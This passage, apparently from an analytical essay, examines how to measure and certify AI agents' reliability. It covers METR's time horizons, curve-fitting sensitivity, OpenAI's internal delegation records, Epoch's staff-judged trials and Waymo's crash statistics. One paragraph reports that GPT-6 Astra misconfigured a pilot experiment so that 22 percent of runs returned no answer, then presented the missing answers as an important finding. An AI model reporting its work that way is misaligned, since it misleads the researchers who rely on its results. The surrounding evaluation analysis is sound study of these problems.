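The results were much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

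Even a few tasks can rule out a high success rate. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would fail two independent tasks in a row only 4 percent of the time, so two clear failures on randomly chosen tasks are enough to rule out 80 percent. Certifying a high success rate takes far more work. To certify 95 percent on evaluation design, METR's researchers would have to read at least 59 designs for different evaluations and find every one useful. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as useful, since readers may disagree about borderline designs.

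METR has only a few judgement tasks so far, which makes it difficult to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are inherently much harder to study and quantify, and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that average accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed.

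Even on work that a computer can check, METR has had to rely on very few tasks for the strongest models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such work. METR based this judgement mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. One task can show that a new model is better than the last one, but it gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed on other tasks.

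### Why there is no 99 percent time horizon

METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99. METR explains that a 99 percent time horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short. For example, the 99 percent time horizon on the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is about 20 seconds. Tasks that short are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. A 99 percent estimate would also depend more on METR's choice of method and on any broken tasks in the suite.

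Under a rule about long tasks, an agent would have to demonstrate a 99 percent time horizon of eight hours on eight-hour tasks. Kwa's estimate of about 300 highly varied tasks at each length is nearly ten times the number of long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. If four people spent eight hours each on every task, timing 300 tasks would alone take 9,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly five years for one person working full time.

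METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50 and 80 percent, since those two have followed similar trends. Even if that is right, the growth rate alone doesn't show whether an agent can complete eight-hour tasks 99 percent of the time. That also requires knowing the agent's current 99 percent time horizon, which for now can be estimated from METR's data only by extending the fitted curve.

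## Estimating 95 and 99 percent reliability from a fitted success curve

Testers can estimate a time horizon without running hundreds of long tasks by fitting one success curve to results on tasks of every length, including the plentiful short ones. They can calculate the horizon at 95 or 99 percent as easily as at 50, but the answer at 99 percent depends mostly on which curve they choose. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives a 99 percent time horizon of about 20 seconds. Other curves that predict METR's data about equally well give 8 seconds or two minutes, and the constant failure rate model gives ten minutes.

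### How the slope sets the 99 percent time horizon

On METR's curve, the time horizon at success rate *p* is

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β is the slope. The formula comes from setting the agent's odds of success, (*h*/*t*)^β, equal to *p*/(1 − *p*).

At 50 percent the bracketed term equals 1, so the slope has no effect. At 99 percent the term equals 1/99, and the slope has a large effect. The 99 percent time horizon is 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon if the slope is 1, but 1/9,801 of it if the slope is 0.5.

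Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and an 80 percent time horizon of about 70 minutes. At 80 percent success, the odds of failure are 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 70/720, or about 0.097. Taking logarithms gives 1/β = 1.68, or a slope β of 0.59. The 99 percent time horizon is then 12 hours × (1/99)^1.68, or about 19 seconds, and the 95 percent time horizon is about five minutes.

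The next table keeps the 50 percent time horizon at 12 hours and changes only the slope.

| Slope | 80 percent horizon | 95 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 min | 2 min | 4 s |
| 0.6 | 71 min | 5 min | 20 s |
| 0.8 | 2.1 h | 18 min | 2.3 min |
| 1 | 3 h | 38 min | 7.3 min |
| 2 | 6 h | 2.8 h | 72 min |

Small errors in the 50 and 80 percent time horizons become large errors in the 99 percent time horizon. If the 80 percent time horizon doubles and the 50 percent one stays the same, the 99 percent time horizon rises tenfold. If the 50 percent time horizon halves and the 80 percent one stays the same, the 99 percent time horizon rises fivefold, even though the agent has done worse on long tasks. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about the method's limitations, described the same effect at 80 percent. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter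 80 percent time horizon because the curve has only two parameters.

The slope also determines the 50 percent time horizon an agent needs to reach a given reliability. To succeed on 99 percent of eight-hour tasks, an agent with a slope of 0.6 would need a horizon of about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. With a slope of 1, it would need about 800 hours, or five months.

### Why the constant failure rate model gives ten minutes

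Under the constant failure rate model, the success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 50 percent time horizon. The time horizon at success rate *p* is therefore *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). If *T* is 12 hours, the horizon is 53 minutes at 95 percent and 10.4 minutes at 99 percent. The 99 percent horizon is about 33 times as long as the one from METR's curve.

The gap comes from how quickly the chance of failure falls as tasks get shorter. With a constant failure rate, the chance of failing a short task is nearly proportional to its length, so a task must be about a tenth as long to cut that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.59, the task must be more than 50 times shorter. The curve's S-shape matters much less, since the same curve with a slope of 1 gives 7.3 minutes.

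METR's results are evidence against the simplest constant failure rate model, in which every task has the same rate. That model predicts an 80 percent time horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, more than three times METR's estimate. But a shallow slope does not show that the agent itself fails often on short tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, also produces a shallow curve, as do errors in the human completion times and a few faulty short tasks.

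Ten-minute tasks would be a good test of the two predictions. The constant failure rate model predicts that Opus 4.6 passes 99 percent of them, and METR's curve predicts 93 percent. Distinguishing the two with about a 5 percent chance of error in either direction would take roughly 90 independent ten-minute tasks. METR's older suite has 162 tasks outside its set of very short ones, ranging from about a minute to 30 hours. The 90 tasks would also need to be nearly free of faults, because if 6 percent were broken, an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would score about 93 percent.

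### Eleven other ways to fit the same results

In March 2026 METR published a study by the statistician Alexander Barry on how much its results depend on such choices. Barry refitted the data with 11 other methods. Some kept the logistic curve but fitted it differently. Others replaced it with a Weibull curve or with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly. Four smoothed the observed success rates without using a formula for the whole curve, for example by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

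For Opus 4.6, the longest 50 percent time horizon from these methods was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80 percent horizon was about twice the shortest. Results varied less for the other agents because they were further from the limit of the suite. Barry did not report horizons above 80 percent, but they can be calculated from each curve's formula. The table lists these horizons for four of the fits.

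| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50 percent | 80 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's method) | 12 h | 70 min | 5 min | 19 s |
| Logistic with a 99.5 percent ceiling | 11.2 h | 77 min | 6 min | 11 s |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min | 3.5 min | 8 s |
| Logistic with one slope for all agents | 8.4 h | 96 min | 15 min | 2 min |

The four curves differ by a factor of only 1.4 at 50 and at 80 percent reliability, but by a factor of about 16 at 99 percent. The Cauchy curve is even more extreme. It would put the 99 percent time horizon for Opus 4.6 at less than a billionth of a billionth of a second if drawn through METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons.

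Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a single slope for all agents predicted best. The other three curves in the table were almost as accurate and differed little from one another. Estimating a separate slope for each agent evidently adds more noise than information. This noise is a serious problem for a 99 percent time horizon, which depends on the slope more than on anything else. The test also measures prediction over the whole suite, so a curve could predict best overall and still be wrong about the rare failures that decide whether an agent reaches 99 percent.

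### A few failures on very short tasks

METR's curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but agents occasionally do, and each such failure has a large effect on the fit. The fitting program scores a failure by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so one failure where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success adds as much penalty as ten failures where it predicts 50 percent. A flatter curve reduces this penalty, so the fit flattens, which raises the 50 percent time horizon and lowers the 80 percent one.

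To measure how failures on short tasks affect the fitted curve, METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now better, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.95 and a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, 12 times the original. Anyone using the 99 percent figure would first have to establish whether the failures on short tasks were the agent's mistakes or faults in the tasks.

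The penalty that METR removed from its program in March 2026 also pulled the slope towards zero. This lengthened the 50 percent time horizons of strong agents, shortened those of weak ones, and generally shortened the 80 percent time horizons of both. At high success rates, a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated time horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour time horizon at 50 percent, estimating the slope as 0.55 instead of 0.6 halves the 99 percent time horizon, from 20 seconds to 10.

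Barry considered pulling each agent's slope towards the average slope of all agents instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, and in the limit every agent has the single shared slope.

Another remedy is to assume that agents sometimes fail however easy the task is. Barry multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that no agent could exceed 99.5 percent at any task length. Barry chose this cap based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, but added that the exact choice had not received careful thought. The choice hardly affects the 50 percent time horizon, but it determines whether a 99 percent horizon exists, because with a failure rate of one in 100, the upper end of the human range, the curve would never reach 99 percent. Showing that an agent's failure rate on trivial tasks is below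 one in 200 would take 598 independent trials without a failure.

### Errors in the human times

Suppose a task listed at ten minutes actually takes a person 40 minutes, and another listed at ten hours takes two and a half hours. An agent will fail the first task more often than its listed length suggests and pass the second more often. Both errors make the success curve look flatter than it is. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* gives the example of a contributor to METR's task suite who found that the data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

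METR estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many of the longest tasks have only an expert's estimate. To see how much these errors matter, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds further random errors to the human times, refits the curve and records how the time horizons change as the errors grow. It then extends that trend backwards to estimate the time horizons with no errors. Barry generated 200 altered datasets at each level of added error.

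For Opus 4.6 on METR's usual curve, the correction lowered the 50 percent time horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80 percent time horizon by 9 percent, to 76 minutes. Both changes make the curve steeper. The corrected figures imply a slope of 0.77 and a 99 percent time horizon of about 70 seconds, nearly four times the uncorrected one. The same correction gives the four curves in the table above 99 percent time horizons between about 40 seconds and two minutes, so errors in the human times may explain much of the difference between the uncorrected curves.

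That agreement is encouraging, but the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50 percent time horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150 percent. Barry could not rule out that the true 50 percent time horizon is anywhere from 0 to 60 percent shorter, or that the true 80 percent time horizon is anywhere from 0 to 50 percent longer. The 99 percent time horizon stays at about 20 seconds if neither changes, and rises to ten minutes, the same as under the constant failure rate model, if both change by the largest amount.

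In a simpler check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent agents' 50 percent time horizons by 10 to 15 percent and had less effect on their 80 percent time horizons. The check cannot correct errors in the times of short tasks, which matter more for high success rates.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 includes the uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the time horizons and the growth trend. METR ignores failed human attempts, which probably makes its tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people are the most likely to give up. Accounting for those attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

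An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the fitted curve, so it shifts the 99 percent time horizon by only that factor. Random errors, which flatten the curve, distort the 99 percent horizon more. But the systematic error that ErnestScribbler calculated, a factor of 2.3, is still serious for a rule about eight-hour tasks, because a task listed at eight hours might really take 3.5 or 18 hours.

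### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In their fuller model, the logarithm of an agent's odds on a task is

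α − βθ,

where α measures the agent's ability, θ is the difficulty of the task and β is a slope that all agents share. The difficulty θ is the sum of a curve that depends on the task's length, an adjustment for its family and an adjustment for the task itself. The curve is a spline, a flexible line that can bend but here may never fall. The model also lets runs of the same task resemble one another. If the runs had been independent, agents would have passed or failed every run on about 60 percent of the tasks they attempted, but the actual figure was 83 percent.

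The spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on families of tasks left out of the fit. On average, both models beat a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from weaker agents with time horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the fitted curves are nearly the same.

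All four estimates of Opus 4.6's 95 percent time horizon in the table above, from 3.5 to 15 minutes, fall inside the flat stretch. If difficulty hardly changes there, an agent that passes 95 percent of two-minute tasks will pass nearly as many 30-minute tasks. A difference of a percentage point or two in its success rate could then move its 95 percent time horizon from one end of the stretch to the other, so two almost identical success curves can give very different time horizons. Testers who want a 95 percent certificate in this range would do better to state a success rate at a chosen task length than a time horizon.

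Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published time horizons, once rescaled, match their own model's ability scores almost perfectly, and more closely than they match that model's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure well which agents are more capable, and by how much, even where its conversion of ability into hours is wrong, but a rule that names eight-hour tasks works only if that conversion is right.

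The comparison of accuracy at particular success rates covers 50 and 80 percent. For a given rate *q*, the score gives a curve a penalty of *q* when an agent fails a task on which the curve predicts a success rate above *q*, and a penalty of 1 − *q* when the agent passes a task on which the curve predicts a rate below *q*. The two penalties are equal at 50 percent, but at 99 percent the penalty for a failure would be 99 times the penalty for a success. Among 300 tasks that an agent passes 99 percent of the time, about three failures would determine which curve scored better.

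Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) uses a similar approach and defines the 80 percent time horizon in two ways. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is for a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The two agree at 50 percent, but at 80 percent the marginal horizon was about ten times shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

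Hard tasks matter more as the required success rate rises. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a slope of 1 and a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours on ordinary tasks, but one task in ten is as hard as an ordinary task 20 times as long. On tasks drawn at random from this mix, its 50 percent time horizon falls by less than a fifth, to 9.8 hours, while its 99 percent time horizon falls by almost two thirds, from 7.3 minutes to 2.6.

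Moss originally wrote that METR's figure was close to the typical version. Kwa replied in the comments that it is closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy alike. Barry agreed that the marginal definition was right, but found in a separate model that recent agents' 80 percent time horizons were about twice METR's estimates. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty, and mentioned that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. Moss accepted having misdescribed METR's method and thought that estimates at 80 percent would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

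Certification requires the marginal definition because the success rate is for a task drawn at random from the stated set. But three people who knew the data well produced 80 percent time horizons ranging from about a tenth of METR's figure to twice it. It seems unlikely that the same data could settle a figure at 99 percent.

### Whether high-reliability horizons follow the same trend

If the slope is the same for every agent, each time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent one, so METR is right to expect similar growth at every success rate. On Barry's curve with a shared slope, the 99 percent time horizon is always about 1/240 of the 50 percent one, so both have the same doubling time. The growth rate is also the most robust part of METR's results. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

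Nobody can check the assumption above 80 percent, and the evidence at 80 percent is weaker than it looks. Kwa warned in January 2026 that the 80 percent time horizon is not a fully independent measurement, since it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 percent one. The trends in the two horizons will therefore tend to agree. An agent could also become much better at long tasks while still occasionally failing easy ones, and its 99 percent time horizon would then barely increase.

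Agents' slopes may also be getting shallower. A comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes a trend toward the shallower slope of the curve fitted to people. The trend was already statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but it became significant across all companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. The commenter considered it too noisy to extrapolate by itself. If the trend is real, the 99 percent time horizon will grow more slowly than METR expects. If the slope fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and the 50 percent horizon stayed the same, the 99 percent horizon would be about a seventh as long.

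*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with people instead of choosing a fixed success rate. It measures the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than the people METR timed, which is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 percent time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The comparison is fair because people also fail many long tasks, but the crossing point is even less stable than a 99 percent time horizon. As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the curves become nearly parallel and can cross at absurd lengths, such as 444 billion minutes.

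Forecasts of the 99 percent time horizon depend on its starting value as well as its growth rate. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that pace, the 99 percent horizon would take about three and a half years to reach eight hours from 20 seconds, but less than two years from ten minutes. Moss adds that the growth rate may not be constant, because exponential growth and several faster or slower patterns fit METR's data equally well.

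Longer tasks may not follow the existing curve. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours, the relation between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again, and that checks based on a straight line would not reveal this. Their analysis covers METR's older suite, and the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 will need the same examination.

Both curves put Opus 4.6 far below 95 percent reliability on eight-hour tasks. METR's curve gives a success rate of 56 percent, and the constant failure rate model gives 63 percent. The choice of curve will matter for agents close to the standard. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 550 hours, about 14 working weeks, would succeed on 99 percent of eight-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant, but on only 93 percent if it followed METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. Only results on eight-hour tasks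 could show which figure was right, and certifying 99 percent would take at least 299 such tasks.

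## What records of agents and driverless cars in use can show

Companies that use agents for their own research run trials on real tasks every working day. If 100 researchers each give an agent one eight-hour task a day, the company has 300 trials after three days, one more than the minimum for certifying a 99 percent success rate. The trials cost nothing extra, because the researchers wanted the work done anyway, and the tasks are less tidy than those in benchmarks. But the researchers choose what to delegate, and often nobody records whether the result was good, whereas benchmark testers choose the tasks themselves and decide in advance what counts as success.

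### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, in reports of September and November 2026. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups. The figures leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, and the chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. These minimums remove the noisiest points, but they are also most likely to exclude rare tasks, which probably include very long ones.

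A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also updated its method, so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

| Time a person would need | Success without intervention, March 2026 | Success without intervention, October 2026 |
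|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

The table's upper band stops at eight hours, so it barely covers long tasks. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that description and still fail most such tasks.

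Sampling error is a minor problem here. If the 35 percent figure came from 50 independent sessions, the minimum in the September chart, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 49 percent. With 1,000 sessions, it would be about 38 percent. The choice of tasks, the missing outcomes and the classifier's mistakes are larger problems, and collecting more sessions does not reduce them.

### What researchers choose to delegate

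A success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if users learn from experience to delegate more of the tasks that agents do well. OpenAI's success rates were 79 percent for training-run checks and 25 percent for inference code. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If training-run checks rose to four-fifths of their requests, it would be 68 percent.

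OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the increase since March. But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

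For certification, the tasks that nobody delegates are a more serious gap. Suppose that researchers delegate half of their long tasks and agents succeed at 95 percent of those. The agents' success rate over all long tasks could then be anywhere from 47.5 to 97.5 percent, depending on how they would do on the other half. The undelegated work is unlikely to resemble the rest. High-level planning, for example, accounted for a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced.

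Anthropic's main measure does cover the work that people keep for themselves. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It is a share of work, not a success rate, and it doesn't separate the tasks in the other 74 percent that Claude would fail from those that nobody asked it to lead.

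A company could remove the selection problem by giving agents a random sample of all the tasks its researchers plan to do, including ones nobody would normally delegate. This would add to the researchers' work, since they would lose time on tasks where the agents failed.

### Uncertain outcomes and human help

Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks and the classifier labels 700 of them, 245 as successes and 455 as failures. The reported success rate is 245/700, or 35 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 24.5 percent (245/1,000), if the other 300 tasks all failed, to 54.5 percent (545/1,000), if they all succeeded.

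In general, if a share *u* of outcomes is uncertain and the success rate among the rest is *s*, the success rate over all tasks lies between

(1 − *u*)*s* and (1 − *u*)*s* + *u*.

The width of this range is *u*, regardless of the number of tasks. If 30 percent of outcomes are uncertain, the range is 30 percentage points wide whether there are a thousand tasks or a million.

| Share of outcomes uncertain | Possible range if the reported rate is 35 percent | Possible range if the reported rate is 98 percent |
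|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 33.3 to 38.3 percent | 93.1 to 98.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 31.5 to 41.5 percent | 88.2 to 98.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 24.5 to 54.5 percent | 68.6 to 98.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 17.5 to 67.5 percent | 49.0 to 99.0 percent |

Even a small share of uncertain outcomes can prevent certification. An agent with a reported rate of 98 percent could not be certified at 95 percent if more than about 3 percent of its outcomes were uncertain. Even an agent with no recorded failures would need a verdict on at least 99 percent of its tasks to be certified at 99 percent. Ruling out a high rate is much easier. With a reported rate of 35 percent, the true rate could reach 80 percent only if at least 69 percent of outcomes were uncertain.

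The extremes of the range are unlikely, but the uncertain tasks probably went worse than the others. Outcomes are easiest to establish for work such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't, and hardest for work that depends on judgement, where METR's measurements also show agents doing worst.

When a person steps in, nobody finds out whether the agent would have finished alone. The November figures don't count such tasks as successes. That is the right way to measure how often agents succeeded unaided, but it may understate how often they could have. Suppose 35 of 100 tasks succeeded without help and half of all successes involved help. Another 35 tasks then succeeded with help, so at most 70 percent could have succeeded without it. If 60 percent of successes involved help, the limit rises to 87.5 percent. OpenAI's September figure for this share was "over half" on four-to-eight-hour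 tasks, so such records may not rule out an 80 percent success rate for agents left alone, even though only 35 percent of tasks succeeded without help.

### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier can make the same two mistakes as a benchmark's grader. If it accepts a share *a* of failures and rejects a share *b* of successes, an agent with a true success rate *p* has a recorded rate of

*r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

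Solving for *p* gives (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). If both error rates are 10 percent, a recorded rate of 35 percent means a true rate of about 31 percent. If both are 20 percent, the true rate is 25 percent. Errors of this size don't change the conclusion that the agents usually needed help or failed.

Classifier errors matter far more near the top of the range. If a classifier rejects 5 percent of successes and accepts 5 percent of failures, a perfect agent would have a recorded success rate of 95 percent, and a 99 percent agent would have a recorded rate of 94.1 percent. Testers can correct the second figure back to 99 percent only if they know the error rates. If the classifier actually rejects 3 percent of successes instead of 5, the same recorded rate means a true rate of 96.8 percent. To learn an error rate that precisely, testers need hundreds of tasks that people have already judged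 correctly.

Having people judge the work directly would be simpler. A company could draw 59 delegated long tasks at random and have experts examine every result. If all 59 were sound, it could certify a 95 percent success rate for the tasks its researchers delegate, without relying on a classifier or having to deal with uncertain outcomes. The company would save the expense of building and running the tasks, but not of checking them. Experts would also need to agree on what sound work is. According to The Rundown AI, people interviewed at OpenAI complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement, so researchers might still throw away some work that runs without errors.

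### Time horizons at work and on benchmarks

Naam used these internal records to test forecasts based on benchmarks. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google are between 80 percent time horizons for the same models. The original version of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, predicted horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Naam also estimated that the leading model on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

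A calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. It represents each band by its geometric mean, about 2.8 hours for the lower band and 5.7 hours for the upper one. A curve of METR's type through the two October figures has a slope of 0.66, a 50 percent time horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, the same as the adjusted estimate that Faisal attributed to Naam. The March figures give horizons of 51 minutes and 13 minutes, respectively. By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon grew to 2.6 times its March length, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third.

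That would matter for any rule about high reliability, and it agrees with Naam's view that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But the calculation draws a curve through only two points and extends it to tasks a tenth as long. A lower success rate on the longer tasks would make the curve steeper and so lengthen the horizon. If the October success rate in the upper band were 33 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16.

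Naam's article also considers the objection that Epoch's capabilities index, which Naam converts into time horizons, may not be the best measure. METR's results, which don't come from the index, put GPT-6 Astra's 80 percent horizon at roughly four hours. That is still 15 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI, a large gap, though less than half of Naam's factor of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing too little to settle the question. METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that couldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much better on benchmarks than in their makers'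 own work.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a fault in a program that has none, or making a bad idea work. If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 57.5 and 43.8 percent, and the 80 percent horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. The four-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then be about five times as long. Impossible tasks, like broken benchmark tasks, distort measurements most at high success rates. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can have an 80 percent horizon.

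None of these corrections closes the gap completely, so a certificate from benchmark tasks should not be read as a certificate for research inside a company. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 40 times, which is too wide a range for converting one kind of horizon into the other.

### A small test with careful judges

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, and its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. They examined only a small amount of work, whereas OpenAI's records cover many tasks but rely on an automated judge. All six models in Hong's November 2026 round fell short of Epoch's standards, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

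*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had described the previous round a few weeks earlier. It covered five categories of work that the staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch's checklists. But a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so the success rate, counting only work usable as it stood, was zero.

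One of the failures would have been hard for an automated judge to catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Because the experiment had run and produced results, only somebody who understood its design would have seen that the main finding came from an error in the set-up.

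If each of the five categories counts as one independent trial, five failures put the upper bound on the success rate at 45 percent. This rules out a success rate of 80 percent if the tasks are a fair sample of Epoch's work. But Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one try. Adding that task back as a success gives one success in six trials and raises the upper bound to 58 percent. A test that drops each task once agents master it will make them look less reliable than they are on the whole job.

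### What 270 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are the best example of real-world use providing a sample that testers could not. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States, traffic crashes killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has that death rate, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three applied to miles instead of tasks.

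A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on the market. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, started service without that proof and accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

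That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. By the autumn of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In both crashes another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, so the deaths are weak evidence of bad driving. However, the human rate of 1.09 counts every death, whoever was at fault, and a fair comparison has to do the same. With one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two it rises to 578 million. Two deaths in 270 million miles put the upper bound on the death rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. So the record is not enough to certify that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, or to rule it out.

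The evidence on injuries is far stronger because injuries are far more common. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 208 over the distance Waymo's cars drove. As a rough guide, if Waymo's total was 82 percent lower, or about 37, the upper bound on its rate would still be 77 percent below the human rate. Sampling error could not plausibly explain such a large difference. The main doubt is whether the comparison is fair, since Waymo chooses where its cars drive and did the analysis itself.

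Many of the difficulties in measuring how often agents fail hardly arise with driverless cars. A serious crash leaves damage and usually a police report, so few outcomes are uncertain and nobody needs an AI classifier to detect crashes. Insurers and governments have also counted human drivers' crashes for decades, so driverless cars can be compared with them. A flawed experiment leaves no such evidence, and nobody has comparable records of how often human researchers fail.

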